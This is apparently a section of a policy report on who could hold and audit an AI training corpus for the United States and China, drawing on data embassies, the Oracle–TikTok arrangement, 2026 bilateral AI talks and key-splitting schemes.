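The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus was legally Singaporean, but Beijing claimed jurisdiction because the company still had a presence in China. In June, the US government barred people outside the United States from using Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, which showed that Singapore could suddenly lose access to American technology. Anthropic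 restored access on 1 July.

Neither case involved a custodian. Manus was a Chinese start-up selling technology to an American buyer, and Beijing might respect a site it had helped to create by treaty. But the cases show that being based in Singapore gives little protection from legal compulsion when the people or technology come from one of the rivals. An audit site would probably be vulnerable in both ways, since its experts would come from the two states and most of its chips would be American designs.

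US export rules could also let Washington stop an audit. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A neutral site that used Nvidia chips to check a Chinese corpus might need an exemption, which Washington could withdraw even if the host country objected.

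The nationality of the company that runs the data centre also matters. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment, while Chinese companies operated 8%, which accounted for 5%. Both countries have laws that can require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. A server hall in Geneva run by an American cloud company is therefore subject to both Swiss and American law.

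The percentages are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects and had little information about China. They also point out that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and how the host government responds. Still, the two rivals should know before an audit whose orders the operator will obey. A public agency of the host state should run the site, and none of the agency's employees there should be citizens of either rival.

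### Data embassies

A treaty can protect a computer room from the host country's courts and police. Estonia wanted a copy of its government data abroad in case of an attack or disaster at home, and signed an agreement with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017 to keep one there. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations already protects embassies, but it was unclear whether that protection covered servers. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first country to test this in court.

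The treaty is printed in Luxembourg's bill to approve it, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017). The treaty's main terms could be adapted for an audit site.

| Subject | Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg | What an audit site would need |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency | Approval from both rivals, and no exception until the machines have wiped themselves |
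| Data | Everything stored counts as Estonian archives, safe from search or seizure | Each state's data stays its own, but both consent in advance to the agreed search |
| Equipment | Estonia owns it, and no legal process can touch it | The same protection for jointly owned machines |
| Communications | Estonia may use encryption and diplomatic couriers | Couriers to deliver the disks and keys, but no open line out |
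| People | No immunities | Immunity for guards, inspectors and assessors |
| Ending the agreement | 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg may return the data only to Estonia's representative | A similar notice period, but deletion after every audit |

The emergency exception is harmless between friendly states, but at an audit site it would let a hostile host set off a fire alarm and send in intelligence officers dressed as firefighters. The lack of immunity for staff would be just as serious, because the host could arrest a guard or order an assessor to testify about what a document contained.

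If Estonia and Luxembourg cannot settle a dispute, three arbitrators decide it. Each country appoints one, and those two choose a president from a third country. If the appointments are not made within three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them, so neither country can block the process by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. Arbitration works well for disputes about rent or access, but it cannot undo the disclosure once a rival has read a confidential document.

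The larger difference is political, because an audit site would hold data from two owners who do not trust each other, and each would worry about the host's friendship with the other. A data embassy holds only one owner's data, and the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, on Luxembourg.public.lu, describes it as a way to keep sensitive data in a "friendly country". Estonia and Luxembourg both belong to the European Union and NATO. Monaco also opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021.

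The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a common framework so that countries would not have to negotiate each data embassy from scratch. Fasel compared it to a Vienna Convention. The framework would support bilateral treaties, not replace them, and covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. Countries could sign a treaty, as Estonia did, or the host could pass a law that lets foreign law apply inside certain data centres, as Bahrain has done. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law with three kinds of hub, ranging from sites reserved for one foreign government to shared sites where a foreign country's law covers only that country's data.

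Several of the framework's recommendations would suit an audit. The guest country could encrypt its data without giving any intermediary a key. The parties would log every access request, including the host's. An independent body, such as a joint commission, would regularly review the monitoring records. According to the paper, legal protection can fail if nobody can observe what happens at the site.

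But it advises governments to start with trusted political allies, so it does not address rivals. Training data may also be what governments are least willing to send abroad. Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's AI work, suggested at Davos that countries could keep training and the data for it at home and use foreign sites only to run finished models. A data embassy for a training corpus would instead put the data itself abroad. State A might accept that for the few days of an audit, but probably not for permanent storage.

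### Oracle and TikTok

The best-known commercial custodian between the United States and China is Oracle, an American software company. TikTok belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, and American officials feared that the Chinese government could demand data about TikTok's American users or influence the videos they saw. In 2022, TikTok began sending all its American traffic through Oracle's cloud. It also proposed that Oracle inspect its source code and build the app from the inspected code, so that nobody could substitute another version.

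Oracle had the skill for the job, but the US government still rejected the plan. It told a federal appeals court in 2024 that Oracle would need an estimated three years to review TikTok's code, which ran to about 2 billion lines. ByteDance's engineers would have kept changing the code in the meantime. Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

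A new company took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. Oracle and two other investors each own 15% of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Oracle stores the users' data and checks that the company follows the security rules.

By the five tests, Oracle is the Americans' custodian, not a neutral one. It owns part of the business it audits, earns money from hosting it, and must obey American courts. China could tolerate this because the data was about Americans and the alternative was losing the American market. If the corpus contained Chinese intelligence reports, Beijing would have no comparable reason to leave it with Oracle.

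The case is more encouraging about code review. The government objected to a huge, constantly changing program written by the suspected party. A short search program that both states have read and that doesn't change during the audit would avoid most of that problem.

A foundation with no shareholders would have fewer conflicts of interest. The SecureDNA foundation holds the master key for a system that DNA companies use voluntarily, but it has never had to serve two governments that wanted opposite results. Any foundation also needs funding and a home country, whose police can search its offices. If State A and State B paid equal shares several years in advance, neither could punish an unwelcome answer by cutting the budget.

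### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but nothing they have announced would need a custodian. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's summary of the results (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November. Both governments confirmed these steps, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

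The channel would carry prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. Two days before Donald Trump and Xi met again, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). It would rely on each government to report its own problems, so it would involve no inspection.

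On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the US-China dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before their release, which is the planned topic closest to an audit. Exchanging testing methods could eventually lead to questions about training data, but the two governments could also test models for years without asking any.

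Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer contact to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Searching a model's training data could not show whether either country keeps that promise, because the promise concerns how armed forces use the model.

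China's list of eight results mentions neither training data nor a third party, and no other published text from these meetings appears to mention either. A new international agency looks unlikely, at least while Trump is president. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. For now, an arrangement between the two governments alone seems more likely than one that gives authority to anyone else.

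### Whether the rivals need a neutral party at all

Some researchers would make neutrality much less important by giving both sides control of the machines. In the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose, State B runs the computers and State A controls what leaves the room. In MIRI's working paper, each state relies only on its own small monitoring devices. Neither design needs an impartial party, because each side guards its own interests.

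If the two states could truly check everything themselves, the audit would be safer without a third party. A third party adds more people who could be bribed, and its intelligence service is probably weaker than either rival's. Past cases also support direct checking over reliance on a neutral host. Mutual inspection lasted 13 years at Votkinsk, the Crypto AG customers who apparently stayed safe were those who could examine the machines, and Singapore's neutrality did not protect Manus.

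Joint control works best for actions that either side can safely refuse, such as opening a door, releasing a key or letting a file leave the building, but it works badly for decisions. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had a joint commission of Americans and Soviets, with no outside member. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The commission could discuss the radar but not rule on it. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

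A corpus audit would produce similar disputes, and some would be harder to settle because State A is not allowed to read the hazard list and State B is not allowed to read the flagged documents. If State B has to take the word of State A's expert that a flagged document is ordinary biology, the audit has failed where it mattered most. An automated judge would reduce the number of such cases, but both states would still have to agree on how to handle disputes over its answers.

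A neutral party may therefore be most useful as a referee who holds no corpus, keys or machines. The two states could appoint a small panel by the method in Estonia's agreement, with one member from each side and a president from neither. An outside authority would break any deadlock over appointments. The members from the two rivals could help write the rules, but only the president and a few neutral assistants would read disputed material. They would read it inside the guarded site and report only whether the list or document met the agreed definition.

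Such a referee would still need scientific skill and acceptance by both sides. But it would see a few disputed documents instead of 10 billion, so a bribed member could leak far less. The choice of host country would also matter less. The host would have to keep its police out and maintain the electricity supply, and there would still be a risk of seizure, but otherwise nobody would have to trust its judgement or its intelligence service with the data.

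The states might also want to keep a sealed copy of the corpus between audits, in case State A later claimed to have lost the original. Giving the key to a single custodian would be a poor choice, because any weakness in that custodian would threaten the whole corpus. The states could instead split the key among five institutions in five countries, so that any three could open the copy together. If each institution has an independent 10% chance of being robbed, bribed or compelled during the life of the agreement, the chance that at least three would fail is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian.

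That figure assumes the failures are independent. If three of the countries depend on the same ally, that ally might get the copy opened with one request. If three of the institutions keep their shares in the same model of device, one hidden flaw could also expose the copy. Each institution should therefore buy its equipment from a different maker and let both rivals inspect it. Many different governments once bought their encryption machines from Crypto AG, which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly controlled.
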